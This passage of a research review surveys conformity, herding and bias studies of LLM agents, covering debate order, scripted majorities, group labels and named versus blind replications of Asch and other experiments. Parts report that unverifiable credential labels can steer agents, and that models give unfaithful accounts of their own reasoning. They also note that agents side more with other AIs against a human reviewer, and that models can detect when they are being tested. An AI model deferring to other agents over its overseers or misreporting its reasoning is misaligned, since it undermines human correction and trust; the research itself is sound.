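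Unlike the agents of Xu and colleagues, these agents had a reason to return to their positions. A Republican agent's prompt describes it as a Republican in every round, so its view stays in the debate even if it makes some concessions early on. An agent answering a science question has no assigned answer, so once it has adopted its peers' answer, nothing in the prompt leads it back to the one it would have given alone. More rounds may also weaken an early influence, but only if some agent still holds a different view.

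Some of the convergence could come from the closing remarks. Bandaru and colleagues found that announcing closing remarks shifted attitudes more than an ordinary last round did, especially in the Republican agents. They ran that comparison separately from the test of speaking order, so it's unclear how much of the order effect had faded before the announcement.

### Early choices without any arguments

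An early lead can influence later agents even if no agent argues for it. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents chose songs from a list of 48, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. They acted one after another and exchanged no messages. Agents in some populations, but not others, could see how many recommendations each song had received so far.

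For each of 13 models, a population of 1,440 agents that did not see these counts measured how appealing the songs were to that model. Sixteen populations of 720 agents did see the counts. In eight of them, the list also put the most recommended songs first, and the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later agents' choices better than the songs' independent appeal did for all 13 models. In the other eight, the list was in random order, and this held for 12 of the 13 models.

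This comparison includes a control that the debate experiments lack, in which the same models choose among the same songs without seeing one another's choices. It also rules out persuasive arguments as the cause. But a song that gets ahead early also has the most supporters, so the comparison doesn't separate the influence of the first choices from the influence of the number of supporters.

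## Conformity to a majority of other agents

Researchers usually study conformity by scripting several peers to give the same answer. Models then often abandon correct answers, especially ones they were unsure of. Some of this may be reasonable, because agreement among several agents can be good evidence. But labels that carry no information about who is right, such as a group colour, also change how readily models follow a majority.

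### How far an agent should move

Suppose an agent is 70% sure that the answer to a two-way question is A. Three peers, each right 70% of the time, all say B. If they judged independently, each of them is 7/3 times as likely to say B when B is right as when A is right. The odds on A start at 7 to 3 and become

7/3 × (3/7)³ = 9/49

This is a probability of about 16%, so the agent should switch. But the three peers might share a source of error, such as the same misleading document. If they always make the same mistakes, they count as one peer, and the odds on A become 7/3 × 3/7 = 1, a probability of 50%.

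| Agent's initial confidence in A | After three independent peers say B | After three peers that count as one say B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 16% | 50% |
| 90% | 41% | 79% |
| 99.9% | 98.7% | 99.8% |

An agent that starts 99.9% sure should still be about 99% sure. It would take nine independent peers of this quality to make it favour B. Conformity is a bias only when an agent changes its belief more than this kind of calculation justifies.

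Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more options. With four options, a peer that is right 70% of the time and spreads its errors evenly has only a 10% chance of naming a particular wrong answer. Each independent peer multiplies the odds in favor of its answer by 7, compared with 7/3 when there are two options, so four agreeing peers outweigh 99.9% confidence in a different answer. Most of the experiments below use six or seven peers and multiple-choice questions. A model that took these peers to be independent and fairly accurate would be right to adopt their answer almost every time.

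Copies of one model are not independent, so they belong closer to the right-hand column of the table. The prompts in these experiments usually give only the peers' answers, not how accurate the peers are or how they reached those answers, so the model has little information about how much weight the agreement deserves.

### Questions with known and unknown answers

In an early test with CogMir, the framework they also used for the gambler's fallacy, Liu and colleagues varied whether the agent could know the answer to a question. They used 100 questions that all seven models in the study answered correctly and consistently, such as which country New York is in, and 100 that nobody could yet answer, such as the weather on a particular day in 2027. When seven simulated peers agreed on an answer, GPT-4 followed them in 0% of the trials with known answers and 99.9% of those with unknown answers.

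Neither result is clear evidence of bias. An agent should ignore a few peers when it is certain of its answer, and it loses nothing by choosing the group's answer when it knows nothing about the question. The agent would be wrong to become more confident about the weather in 2027, since its peers can't know it either, but its choice of answer doesn't show whether its confidence changed. The percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

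The models in CogMir often became more likely to follow the majority when there was a lone dissenter, whereas Asch's subjects erred much less often when they had a truthful partner.

### Peers with a good or bad record

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested whether an agent's past experience of its peers affects its answers. Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Six scripted peers answer each question, and the agent under test answers last. There are five protocols:

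| Protocol | Peers in earlier rounds | Peers in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | None | None |
| Correct Guidance | None | All right |
| Wrong Guidance | None | All give the same wrong answer |
| Trust | All right | All give the same wrong answer |
| Doubt | All give the same wrong answer | All right |

Nobody tells the agent which answers were right, so it has to judge its peers' record for itself. For the last three protocols, the main measure is

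conformity rate = questions right alone but wrong under the protocol ÷ questions right alone

For Correct Guidance, Weng and colleagues instead measured the share of initially wrong answers that became right. They tested 11 models, all now old, and the table shows the largest in each of five series.

| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
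| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Average | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% |

Wrong Guidance comes closest to Asch's experiment. The average conformity rate was higher under Trust, where the peers had a good record. Some increase is reasonable, because an agent that starts with no idea how accurate its peers are, and then sees them answer five questions correctly, should put the chance that they get the sixth right at about 86% (6/7, by Laplace's rule of succession).

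The Doubt column measures a harmful social influence that is the opposite of conformity. The peers are right in the final round, so an agent that had the right answer alone and now gives a wrong one has moved away from the majority. Weng and colleagues also conclude that models learn to doubt their peers more readily than to trust them, but that holds for only three of the five models in the table.

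The rates probably include some changes that have nothing to do with the peers' answers. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time by luck. If the longer prompt makes it guess again, it will lose three quarters of those lucky answers. BenchForm has no control for such changes, but a control in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) gives an idea of how large this effect can be. When six peers said only that they were unsure, four small models changed 25% of their answers on average.

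Weng and colleagues also calculated an *independence rate*, the share of questions a model answered correctly on its own that it still answered correctly under both Trust and Doubt. The rate rose with model size, from 19.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 to 57.6% for the 72-billion-parameter version. The smaller model nearly always followed its peers, whether they were right or wrong. Correct Guidance fixed 98.7% of its errors, and Wrong Guidance spoiled 95.3% of its correct answers.

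A longer history made the agents somewhat less independent. As the number of earlier rounds rose from one to five, Llama 3 70B's conformity rate under Trust rose from 33.9% to 44.4%, and its independence rate fell from 35.1% to 28.6%. The size of the majority had a larger effect. Under Doubt, the model's conformity rate was 69.9% when all six peers agreed and 32.6% when three of them dissented.

Qwen2 72B responded differently to a single dissenter, with its rate under Trust rising from about 30% to 40%. But the dissenter had given wrong answers in all the earlier rounds, while the majority had given right ones. An agent that judged its peers by their record would have good reason to discount the dissenter, so this isn't a fair test of whether an ally helps.

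After agents had made some of the harmful or helpful changes, Weng and colleagues asked them why they had chosen their answers. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the influence of its peers in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B in only 7 of 260. Both models had changed their answers when the peers were present, so their explanations are poor evidence of what caused the answers. This suggests that asking an agent whether it was influenced isn't a reliable way to detect conformity.

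Two changes to the prompt reduced conformity, but not consistently. Replacing "You are a helpful assistant" with a description of an independent thinker raised the independence rate from 28.6% to 40.0% for Llama 3 70B and from 57.6% to 68.6% for Qwen2 72B. Asking the model to double-check its answer raised Llama's rate to 68.5%. It had little effect on Qwen's rate and increased Qwen's conformity under Trust from 30.5% to 45.0%, because on reflection the model often dropped its own answer for the majority's.

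### Harder questions and less confident models

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, used a stricter measure. They scored each model only on questions it had answered correctly alone, and counted only switches to the wrong answer its peers gave. They tested 12 open-weight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks. These included school and college science, logic puzzles and a version of Asch's experiment with lines drawn as rows of equals signs. Seven scripted peers each gave an answer letter without an explanation.

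The models conformed in 13.3% of trials on average. The six models that solved at least 70% of the questions alone conformed in 10.4%. Soffer and colleagues compare this with 32% in Asch's original 1951 report. His 1955 article gives 36.8%.

The comparison with people is loose, because Asch's subjects almost never misjudged the lines alone, while a model that answers 70% of questions correctly may be guessing on many of them. For example, a model might reliably answer 60% of the questions and pick at random from four options on the rest. It would be right 70% of the time, and one in seven of its correct answers would be a guess. If it adopted its peers' answer whenever it was guessing and never otherwise, its conformity rate would be about 14%. A rate of 10.4% could therefore come entirely from questions on which deferring to peers was reasonable.

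The pattern across tasks fits this explanation. For each model, Soffer and colleagues ranked the tasks by how hard the other 11 models found them. Models tended to conform more on the harder tasks (an average correlation of 0.48). Larger models solved far more questions, but size and accuracy significantly predicted a model's average conformity only when the models used step-by-step reasoning.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, measured uncertainty more directly. They tested four families of small models and used the probability a model gave its own answer as its confidence. Models were initially significantly less confident on questions where they later conformed at least once than on questions where they never did. Llama 3 8B also conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 across 57 subjects.

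To control for the longer prompt, Zhu and colleagues had the peers each give a randomly chosen wrong answer instead of all agreeing. Adding more of these peers had little effect on Llama's accuracy, so agreement among peers mattered, not the extra speakers or text.

These models are much weaker than the best models of 2026, but newer models show a similar pattern. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in a sentence 100 times. For example, GPT-6 Luna most often filled the blank in "_____ destruction of the rainforest" with "relentless". Any word that a model wrote at least five times counted as already plausible to it. Another model then supplied words that the tested model had never written, which were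 close, moderately close or distant in meaning to its most frequent word.

The model then chose from four options, 100 times alone and 100 times after seeing a list of other participants' answers. The list always favoured the word in a pair that the model chose less often alone. For pairs that included a model's favourite word, the table shows how much more often the model chose the other word when ten participants named it.

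| The other word in the pair | Average increase, percentage points |
|---|---|
| One the model already found plausible | 49 |
| A new word near in meaning | 30 |
| A new word moderately close in meaning | 24 |
| A new word far in meaning | 0 |

All six models conformed when the alternative was plausible, with shifts ranging from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. No model shifted by more than two points when one word in a pair was far in meaning. Increasing the number of participants from one to five had a clear effect, but increasing it from five to ten changed the averages by less than three points.

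The 49-point shift isn't an error rate, because an agent choosing between two good words has little reason to resist the group's choice. It is more informative that even ten participants didn't persuade the models to adopt a distant word that the models found implausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model to such a word through a series of small, plausible steps, but they didn't test this. Their results come from only ten sentences, and the 49-point average covers only 36 questions, only two of them for Gemini 4 Argon.

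### One dissenter among the peers

When Soffer and colleagues replaced one of the seven wrong peers with a correct one, average conformity hardly changed, rising from 13.3% to 14.1%. Five of the 12 models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, conformed more. The four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed less, but only by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points.

More allies did help. The table shows the conformity rate by the number of correct peers among the seven.

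| Model size (billions of parameters) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| 7 to 14 | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 27 and above | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The smaller models mostly gave up the wrong answer as the correct peers approached a majority. An agent that treats each peer's answer as evidence would also respond weakly to one dissenter, since six answers against one is still a large margin. The sharp drop in conformity among Asch's subjects when they had an ally is harder to explain this way. It suggests that some of them knew the right answer but needed company to say it, which the interviews also indicated. The models' results give little sign of such a need, but counting answers doesn't explain why some models followed the majority more when one peer contradicted it.

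Zhu and colleagues found that adding a peer that gave an incorrect answer different from the majority's reduced conformity in the most susceptible models, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Because this peer did not support the correct answer, its effect may come from breaking the unanimity or interrupting a run of identical answers. The two studies used different models and prompts, so it is hard to say why a wrong dissenter helped in one while a correct dissenter barely helped in the other.

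### Group labels and credentials

Soffer and colleagues then changed only what the prompt told the model about its peers. In one version, the model was in Group Blue and its peers were in either Group Blue or Group Green. In another, the peers were described as either AI assistants or people. In a third, they were described as either models of the same family or GPT models. The peers always gave the same wrong answers. Without any labels, the average conformity rate was 13.3%.

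| Label | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Group colour | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The colours provide the clearest evidence of bias in these experiments. A peer in Group Green is as likely to be right as one in Group Blue, so the difference between 16.4% and 4.2% can't be a sensible response to evidence. Swapping the colours made almost no difference. The direction of the effect matches a 1990 human experiment, in which Abrams and colleagues found 58% conformity to people's own group and 8% to the other group. However, the models' response to their own group was much weaker than people's.

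In this experiment, distrust of the other group made the models more accurate because the majority was always wrong. If the majority were right, the same distrust would presumably make them less accurate, since the label would lead them to ignore correct answers.

The results for model families need more caution. The increase from 13.3% to 16.4% for the model's own family wasn't statistically significant. The other family was always GPT, so the low rate in the last column could reflect what models have learned about GPT rather than a general distrust of other families.

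When the majority belonged to the model's own group, adding an ally from the other group who gave the correct answer raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%, averaged over the three kinds of label. In the AI-or-human version, a single person giving the correct answer against a majority of AI assistants raised conformity from 17.4% to 20.0%. A human reviewer who objects to a mistake might therefore make an agent more likely to side with the other agents.

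Credentials had a larger effect. When the prompt described the wrong majority as safety-aligned or safety-audited and didn't give the model's own status, conformity rose to 19.6%. It fell to 6.2% when the prompt described the majority as lacking the credential. The highest rate, 35.8%, came when the model and the majority both had the credential and the lone correct ally did not. A credential can be relevant evidence about a peer, but safety training is weak evidence that a peer can solve a logic puzzle. The models had no way to check the claim, so anyone who can write such a label can change an agent's answer.

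Qu and colleagues found a similar effect with job titles. They had peers with titles such as "team leader" give one answer and the remaining peers give the other. Increasing the number of titled peers from one to five made the models about 30 percentage points more likely to switch to those peers' answer when it was right, and 28 points more likely when it was wrong. But part of this increase must come from the size of the majority, because each additional peer given a title also switched to the titled peers' answer.

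In experiments by Soffer and colleagues, models conformed less when asked to reason before answering. Without group labels, reasoning halved the conformity rate, from 13.3% to 6.7%. The researchers conclude that reasoning also removes most of the effect of group labels, because neither group's rate then differed significantly from the unlabelled rate on average. The two groups' rates still differed significantly from each other, at 8.1% for a majority from the model's own group and 5.6% for one from the other group, so reasoning made the effect much smaller but did not eliminate it.

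### Harmful and helpful changes

Conformity helps a group when the majority is right, so an agent that never changes its answer isn't ideal. Qu and colleagues measured both helpful and harmful conformity with the same models and questions. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, read the answers of six scripted peers and then answered again.

| Peers | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
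|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All wrong | 62.9% | Not measured |
| All right | Not measured | 51.5% |

The rate of harmful changes was 47 points higher when peers were unanimously wrong than when they were mixed, while the rate of helpful changes was only 19 points higher when peers were unanimously correct. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. They also point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which could limit how much its peers can help.

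Using the mixed condition as the baseline exaggerates the difference. In that condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the correct answer already had the most votes. Making the peers unanimously correct added three votes for it, while making them unanimously wrong added five votes for one wrong answer and removed all three correct votes.

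Qwen2.5 7B followed unanimous peers almost equally in both directions. It abandoned 95.5% of its right answers when the peers were wrong and corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers when the peers were right. But its helpful changes rose by only 43 points, because it had already corrected 55.6% of its errors with mixed peers, while its harmful changes rose by 91 points from a baseline of 4.1%.

The other three models tested by Qu and colleagues gave up right answers more often than wrong ones when their peers were unanimous. In BenchForm, however, six of the seven Qwen and Llama models with published figures for both directions gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, corrected 29.0% of its errors under Correct Guidance and lost 10.0% of its right answers under Wrong Guidance. One difference between the studies is that Qu and colleagues' models had already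 committed to an answer in the same conversation, while those in BenchForm answered after seeing their peers' answers. Neither pattern seems general enough to treat as a rule.

Even a real asymmetry wouldn't mean that listening to peers is harmful overall, since that also depends on how often the peers are right. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time alone and responds to unanimous peers at the average rates in the table. If the peers' accuracy is unrelated to the agent's, listening to them breaks even when they are right about 65% of the time:

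0.4 × 0.515 × 0.65 ≈ 0.6 × 0.629 × 0.35

When an agent and its peers are copies of the same model, the peers are less likely to be right on questions the agent gets wrong, so they have fewer chances to correct it. They are also less likely to mislead the agent, because they tend to be right when it is right.

When all the peers gave the same wrong answer, errors also became more uniform. Of the answers that were already wrong, 56.8% changed to the peers' wrong answer. Such errors are harder for a later vote to correct than scattered ones, because the wrong answer has more support.

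Step-by-step reasoning and reflection made the models less likely to switch to their peers' answer, whether the peers were right or wrong. Reasoning reduced harmful changes under unanimous wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also reduced helpful ones. Asking the models to reconsider their second answer reduced harmful changes to 41.2% and helpful ones from 52.7% to 33.4%. These figures include the trials with job titles. Qu and colleagues found that reflection mainly led the models back to their first answer, whether or not it was correct. Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning halved conformity, but it may also have reduced helpful changes, which they couldn't measure because their majorities were always wrong.

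In *CONCAT* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), free-running agents debated school mathematics problems. Agents that read others' answers changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. This doesn't establish that wrong answers were more persuasive, because the agents may have started with more right answers than wrong ones. For example, if agents start with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, then change 10% of the right answers to wrong ones and correct 30% of the wrong ones, they lose eight right answers and gain six.

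### Why models follow the majority

Uncertainty is the best-supported explanation for conformity. Models conformed more when they had given their own answer a low probability, when the questions were harder and when they already found the alternative plausible. This makes much of their conformity look like a response to evidence, but it doesn't show that they weigh the evidence correctly. Testing that would require telling an agent how accurate its peers are, measuring its confidence before and after it reads their answers, and comparing the change with the one justified by the peers' accuracy.

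Training that rewards agreeable answers is a less convincing explanation for conformity. Zhu and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models conformed less than their base versions, by a large margin for Llama 3 and Gemma 2 and a small one for the other two families. Soffer and colleagues add that such training rewards pleasing the user, not a third party in the conversation, and wouldn't explain why a model agrees less with Group Green than with unlabelled peers.

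This evidence doesn't rule out the explanation. Instruction training also changes how well a model handles a question in dialogue form, which could hide a greater willingness to agree. Models significantly discounted majorities from the other outside groups, but not a majority of people. Training to defer to people could be the reason. Soffer and colleagues also suggest a simpler reason, that models assume unlabelled participants in a study are human.

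A model doesn't need to recognise its peers as similar to itself to be influenced more by its own group. Colour labels had nearly the same effect as the AI label when the majority came from the model's own group, and a much larger effect when the majority came from the other group. Trust in similar models may therefore not be why AI assistants had more influence than people. Soffer and colleagues think the most likely source of this bias is human writing, which contains many examples of people trusting insiders and doubting outsiders.

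Part of the effect may also come from repetition. Zhu and colleagues replaced the list of identical answers with one sentence saying that all the earlier participants had chosen the same option. This substantially reduced conformity, although both versions contained the same information and an agent that weighed only the evidence should have responded equally to them. However, the sentence came from an organiser instead of the participants, so the change of speaker may also have contributed to the reduction.

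An experiment could test whether agents trust similar models too much. One agent would read three answers from copies of itself, and another would read three from unrelated models with the same stated accuracy. The unrelated models should have more influence because they are less likely to share an error. If the copies had more influence, the agent would be giving extra weight to agreement that provides weaker evidence.

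## What happens when the experiment is not named

Language models are trained on text that describes Asch's experiment and its result. When a model agrees with a unanimous wrong majority, the majority may have influenced it, or it may be reproducing the behavior that text describes. Bose tried to separate these explanations by running the same tasks with and without naming the experiment. One model followed the majority in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment and in none when it didn't. This result weakens demonstrations of bias that rely on famous experiments with obvious answers, but it is much less informative about hard questions or negotiations.

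### Tests the models have already read

*Machine Psychology* (2023) criticised researchers for giving models published psychology tests without changing the wording, because a model might only be reproducing text from its training data. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024) raised the same concern about fallacy questions in the style of Kahneman and Tversky. This contamination can make a model look unbiased if it reproduces the correct solution, or biased if it reproduces the usual human answer.

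Models can also use their knowledge of a test to produce a particular result. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the questions, understand the scoring and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

Bose's benchmark, PsyAgentBench, separately varies whether the prompt names the experiment and which version of the task it contains. In the *named* condition, the prompt identifies the experiment the agent is taking part in. In the *blind* condition, the prompt describes the task as routine work and contains no psychological terms. The task is either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure, which Bose wrote to overlap as little as possible with likely training data. Some prompts also begin with a sentence giving the agent an agreeable or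 a disagreeable personality.

Each combination ran with 20 random seeds and 8 to 12 items. The published data contain 41,904 trials from seven experiments, but two did not work as intended and Bose leaves them out of the main results. The trials are repeated calls to at most three models, so they are not comparable to 41,904 human subjects.

### One Asch trial in four versions

Suppose the standard line is 15 units long and the agent must choose the line that matches it from three others. Five scripted peers answer first, and all choose the same wrong line. In the blind version, the agent reads that this is a group task. In the named version, it reads that it is taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. The invented versions replace the lines with strings of symbols, and five peers again all choose the same wrong match.

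The table shows how often gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, gave the peers' wrong answer when it had no assigned personality.

| Content | Blind | Named |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 0% | 83.3% |
| Strings of symbols | 0% | 39.2% |

Each figure comes from 120 trials, so a rate of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, conformed in less than 1% of trials in all four versions.

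A general tendency to follow majorities would also have appeared in the blind condition. A model that had memorised the published conformity rate would have conformed in about 37% of the line trials, less than half of gpt-oss-120B's rate. It seems more likely that the model was imitating how a subject is expected to behave. In some trials it stated the correct answer and then wrote that it was following the group anyway. A model's explanations are weak evidence of what caused its answers, but these suggest that it had not misjudged the lines.

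However, the label also contains the word "conformity", which the model could take as a hint or even an instruction. Bose suggests testing a wrong label, such as naming anchoring in a conformity task. Two further labels would help to separate the possibilities:

| Label | What conformity would suggest |
|---|---|
| An experiment by Solomon Asch, with no mention of conformity | The model supplies the expected behaviour from memory |
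| A study of conformity, with no mention of Asch | The word itself works as a hint |
| A study of anchoring | Any psychological label can disturb the answer |

People seem less sensitive to such information, at least in some kinds of experiment. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes a test by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the size of the effects.

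### An agreeable or disagreeable personality

The agreeable sentence described the agent as warm, cooperative and valuing group harmony highly. With this sentence and the experiment named, all three models conformed more than they had without it:

| Model | Lines | Strings of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.2% | 3.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 96.7% | 85.8% |

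Nearly all of the conformity effect in Llama 3.3 70B disappeared when symbols replaced Asch's lines, although its 46.2% on the line task had looked like a successful replication. Bose takes this as a sign that the model was recalling the specific experiment. The symbol task was harder for the Llama models, which made errors in up to 10% of its trials when they answered alone. But a harder task would normally increase conformity, so the difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the fall.

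Bose concludes that gpt-oss-120B has a more general response, because it kept 89% of its conformity on the invented task with the agreeable sentence included. Without that sentence, the model kept only 47% (39.2 ÷ 83.3), so memory of the original experiment may matter more for this model than the 89% suggests.

The disagreeable sentence eliminated conformity in all three models. It described the agent as sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others, which is close to telling it not to conform. Bose therefore treats both sentences as instructions, not as evidence about personality. The agreeableness prompts that Xu, Hooi and Qiao used in debates have the same weakness.

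### Anchoring on known and invented quantities

Bose ran the remaining experiments only on gpt-oss-120B. Naming the experiment had little effect on anchoring, but the content of the questions had a very large effect. On general-knowledge questions, the median anchoring index was exactly zero in all six combinations of label and personality. On questions about invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model gave answers close to the anchor. With no assigned personality, naming the experiment raised the index on invented quantities only from 0.95 to 1.01.

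The high values aren't clear evidence of bias. If someone asks for the price of a commodity that doesn't exist and mentions one number, that number is the only information available. A simple rule for combining two uncertain estimates gives the anchor a weight of

weight = u² ÷ (u² + a²)

Here u is the typical error of what the agent already knows, and a is the typical error of the anchor as an estimate. The weight on the anchor is zero if the agent knows the answer, since u is then zero, and close to 1 if the agent knows nothing, since u is then very large. The model's results match both extremes, but the rule justifies giving the anchor any weight only if the anchor carries some information.

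The informative questions are those where an agent knows something but not the exact answer. The human baseline for anchoring comes from such questions. Bose did not test them, but Lou and Sun did, and found substantial anchoring in GPT-4. Bose's findings of zero anchoring come from questions that the model could answer without help, so they don't contradict the earlier findings.

In 3% to 4% of the invented items, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger. The median does not reflect these estimates, which would have made an average almost meaningless.

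### Framing and sunk costs

Bose tested the framing effect by describing the same choice in terms of gains or losses. In the classic problem, a programme certain to save 200 of 600 people from a disease is the same as one under which 400 die, but people choose it more often when they read about the lives saved. The measure is the share of trials in which the agent takes the sure option when it reads about gains, minus the share when it reads about losses. The human figure is about 0.50. A negative value means the agent chose the sure option more often when it read about losses.

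| Scenario | Label | Disagreeable | No personality | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | Blind | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Disease outbreak | Named | −0.32 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Invented logistics failure | Blind | −0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Invented logistics failure | Named | −0.46 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

With no assigned personality, the model showed a framing effect close to zero unless the prompt named the experiment. When the prompt did name it, the model took the sure option in 99.4% of the disease trials about gains and 37.5% of those about losses. In the blind condition, it nearly always took the sure option. That preference may have been too strong for a small framing effect to change its choices, so the near-zero results don't rule out a weak bias.

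Naming the experiment had a larger effect on the invented scenario than on the famous one, which is hard to explain if the model was recalling the published percentages. The model may instead have learned more generally that wording is supposed to change people's choices in such experiments. But the increase appears in only two of the three columns, and there was only one scenario of each kind, so it could be specific to those two texts.

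The disagreeable sentence reversed the framing effect when the prompt named the experiment. In the blind condition, it made the model choose the sure option about half the time instead of nearly always. One sentence can therefore change an agent's basic preference as well as its bias, and an experimenter who looked only at the difference between gains and losses might miss the change in preference.

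None of the 12 combinations produced the sunk cost fallacy. The effect was exactly zero in nine of them and at most 0.02 in either direction in the other three, compared with about 0.35 in people. But the prompt stated that continuing the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective, so the correct choice was obvious. MindScope found the fallacy in dialogues where another agent encouraged it, and Bose's test had no such agent.

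Other work supports part of this result. Bose cites Pagliaro's *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2026), which found weak or negligible sunk cost effects in eight models and weak anchoring on factual quantities. Pagliaro also found that, for most of the biases tested, differences between versions of a prompt contributed more uncertainty than random variation between trials did. This is a reason not to rely on a bias found with only one version of a prompt.

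### When the model refuses to take part

In a *minimal-group* experiment, people divide points between members of groups that have almost no meaning, and they tend to favour their own. Bose used the textbook groups, which are supposedly based on a preference for the painters Klee or Kandinsky, and invented groups assigned by a coin toss. With no personality, gpt-oss-120B often refused to divide the points:

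| Groups | Refusals, blind | Refusals, named |
|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky | 14.4% | 23.8% |
| Coin toss | 19.4% | 10.0% |

Either personality sentence reduced refusals to below 5% in every condition. The label had opposite effects on the two kinds of group. Bose suggests the label may have made clear that the coin-toss task was a harmless exercise rather than real discrimination.

Refusals make the measured favouritism hard to interpret. Suppose the model refuses in 24 of 100 trials and favours its own group by an average of 0.22 in the other 76, on a scale where 1 means giving its own group everything. The average over all 100 trials would be 0.17 if the model would have divided the points equally in the missing trials, and 0.41 if it would have given everything to its own group. The refusals also differ between conditions, so a change in favouritism could come entirely from which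 trials are missing.

Bose's software at first counted these refusals as unreadable answers because the model used curly apostrophes and the software searched for straight ones. Researchers who discard unreadable answers could therefore lose an important result without noticing.

The two experiments that Bose excluded failed for other reasons. In one, a peer sometimes did the agent a favour before asking for a costly one. The agreeable agent always agreed and the disagreeable agent almost never did, whether or not it had received a favour, because the personality sentence determined the response too strongly for the favour to affect it.

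The other experiment tested the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their preferences. Bose used repeated answers from one model as the population. If 95 of 100 copies choose the same option and each guesses that 65% will agree, the apparent 30-point underestimate shows only that copies of a model are more alike than people are. Any experiment that uses copies of one model to represent a human group can have this problem.

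### Recognising an experiment and reproducing it

A model may still recognise the experiment when it isn't named, because five people giving the same obviously wrong answer is a distinctive situation. That recognition could lead the model to resist the majority, so the blind rate of 0% might underestimate how often it would conform in an unfamiliar situation.

The model might also recognise that it is being tested without knowing which experiment it is in. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for this in the internal activity of six models. A simple classifier trained on that activity could distinguish test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. In each model, the best version rated a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models represent the difference, but not that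 doing so changes their answers.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) compared recognition with behaviour more directly in *HumanStudy-Bench*. They gave models the materials of published experiments and then asked whether the models could name the source. In one experiment, people had read about a company chairman whose decision affected the environment as a side effect. When the effect was harmful, 82% said he had caused it intentionally, but when it was beneficial, only 23% did. Another experiment was a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the amount triples and the second player decides how much to return.

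The table shows how often each model identified the source, followed by the estimated probability that the model's data and the human data supported the same conclusion about the effect.

| Model | Chairman: identified | Chairman: agreement | Trust game: identified | Trust game: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 0.998 | 95% | 0.293 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5% | 0.997 | 65% | 0.353 |

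gpt-oss-120B almost perfectly reproduced the chairman result although it could rarely name the experiment, and both models failed to reproduce a game that they usually recognised. Changing the wording or removing the names of people and places also had little effect. Across four models, agreement fell from 0.968 to no lower than 0.916 on the chairman experiment and from 0.352 to no lower than 0.321 on the trust game.

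gpt-oss-120B sometimes behaves like an experiment's subjects even when the experiment isn't named. Unlike Asch's task, the question about the chairman's intentions has no obvious correct answer to override. But these tests don't rule out an influence from training, because a model can learn how people usually answer such questions without remembering where the questions came from.

The same dispute has arisen over games in which pairs of agents earn points by choosing the same name. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) described such a game ten times to each of 14 models. Most of the models identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. Barrie and Törnberg argued that agents which settle on a shared name may therefore be reproducing results from their training data.

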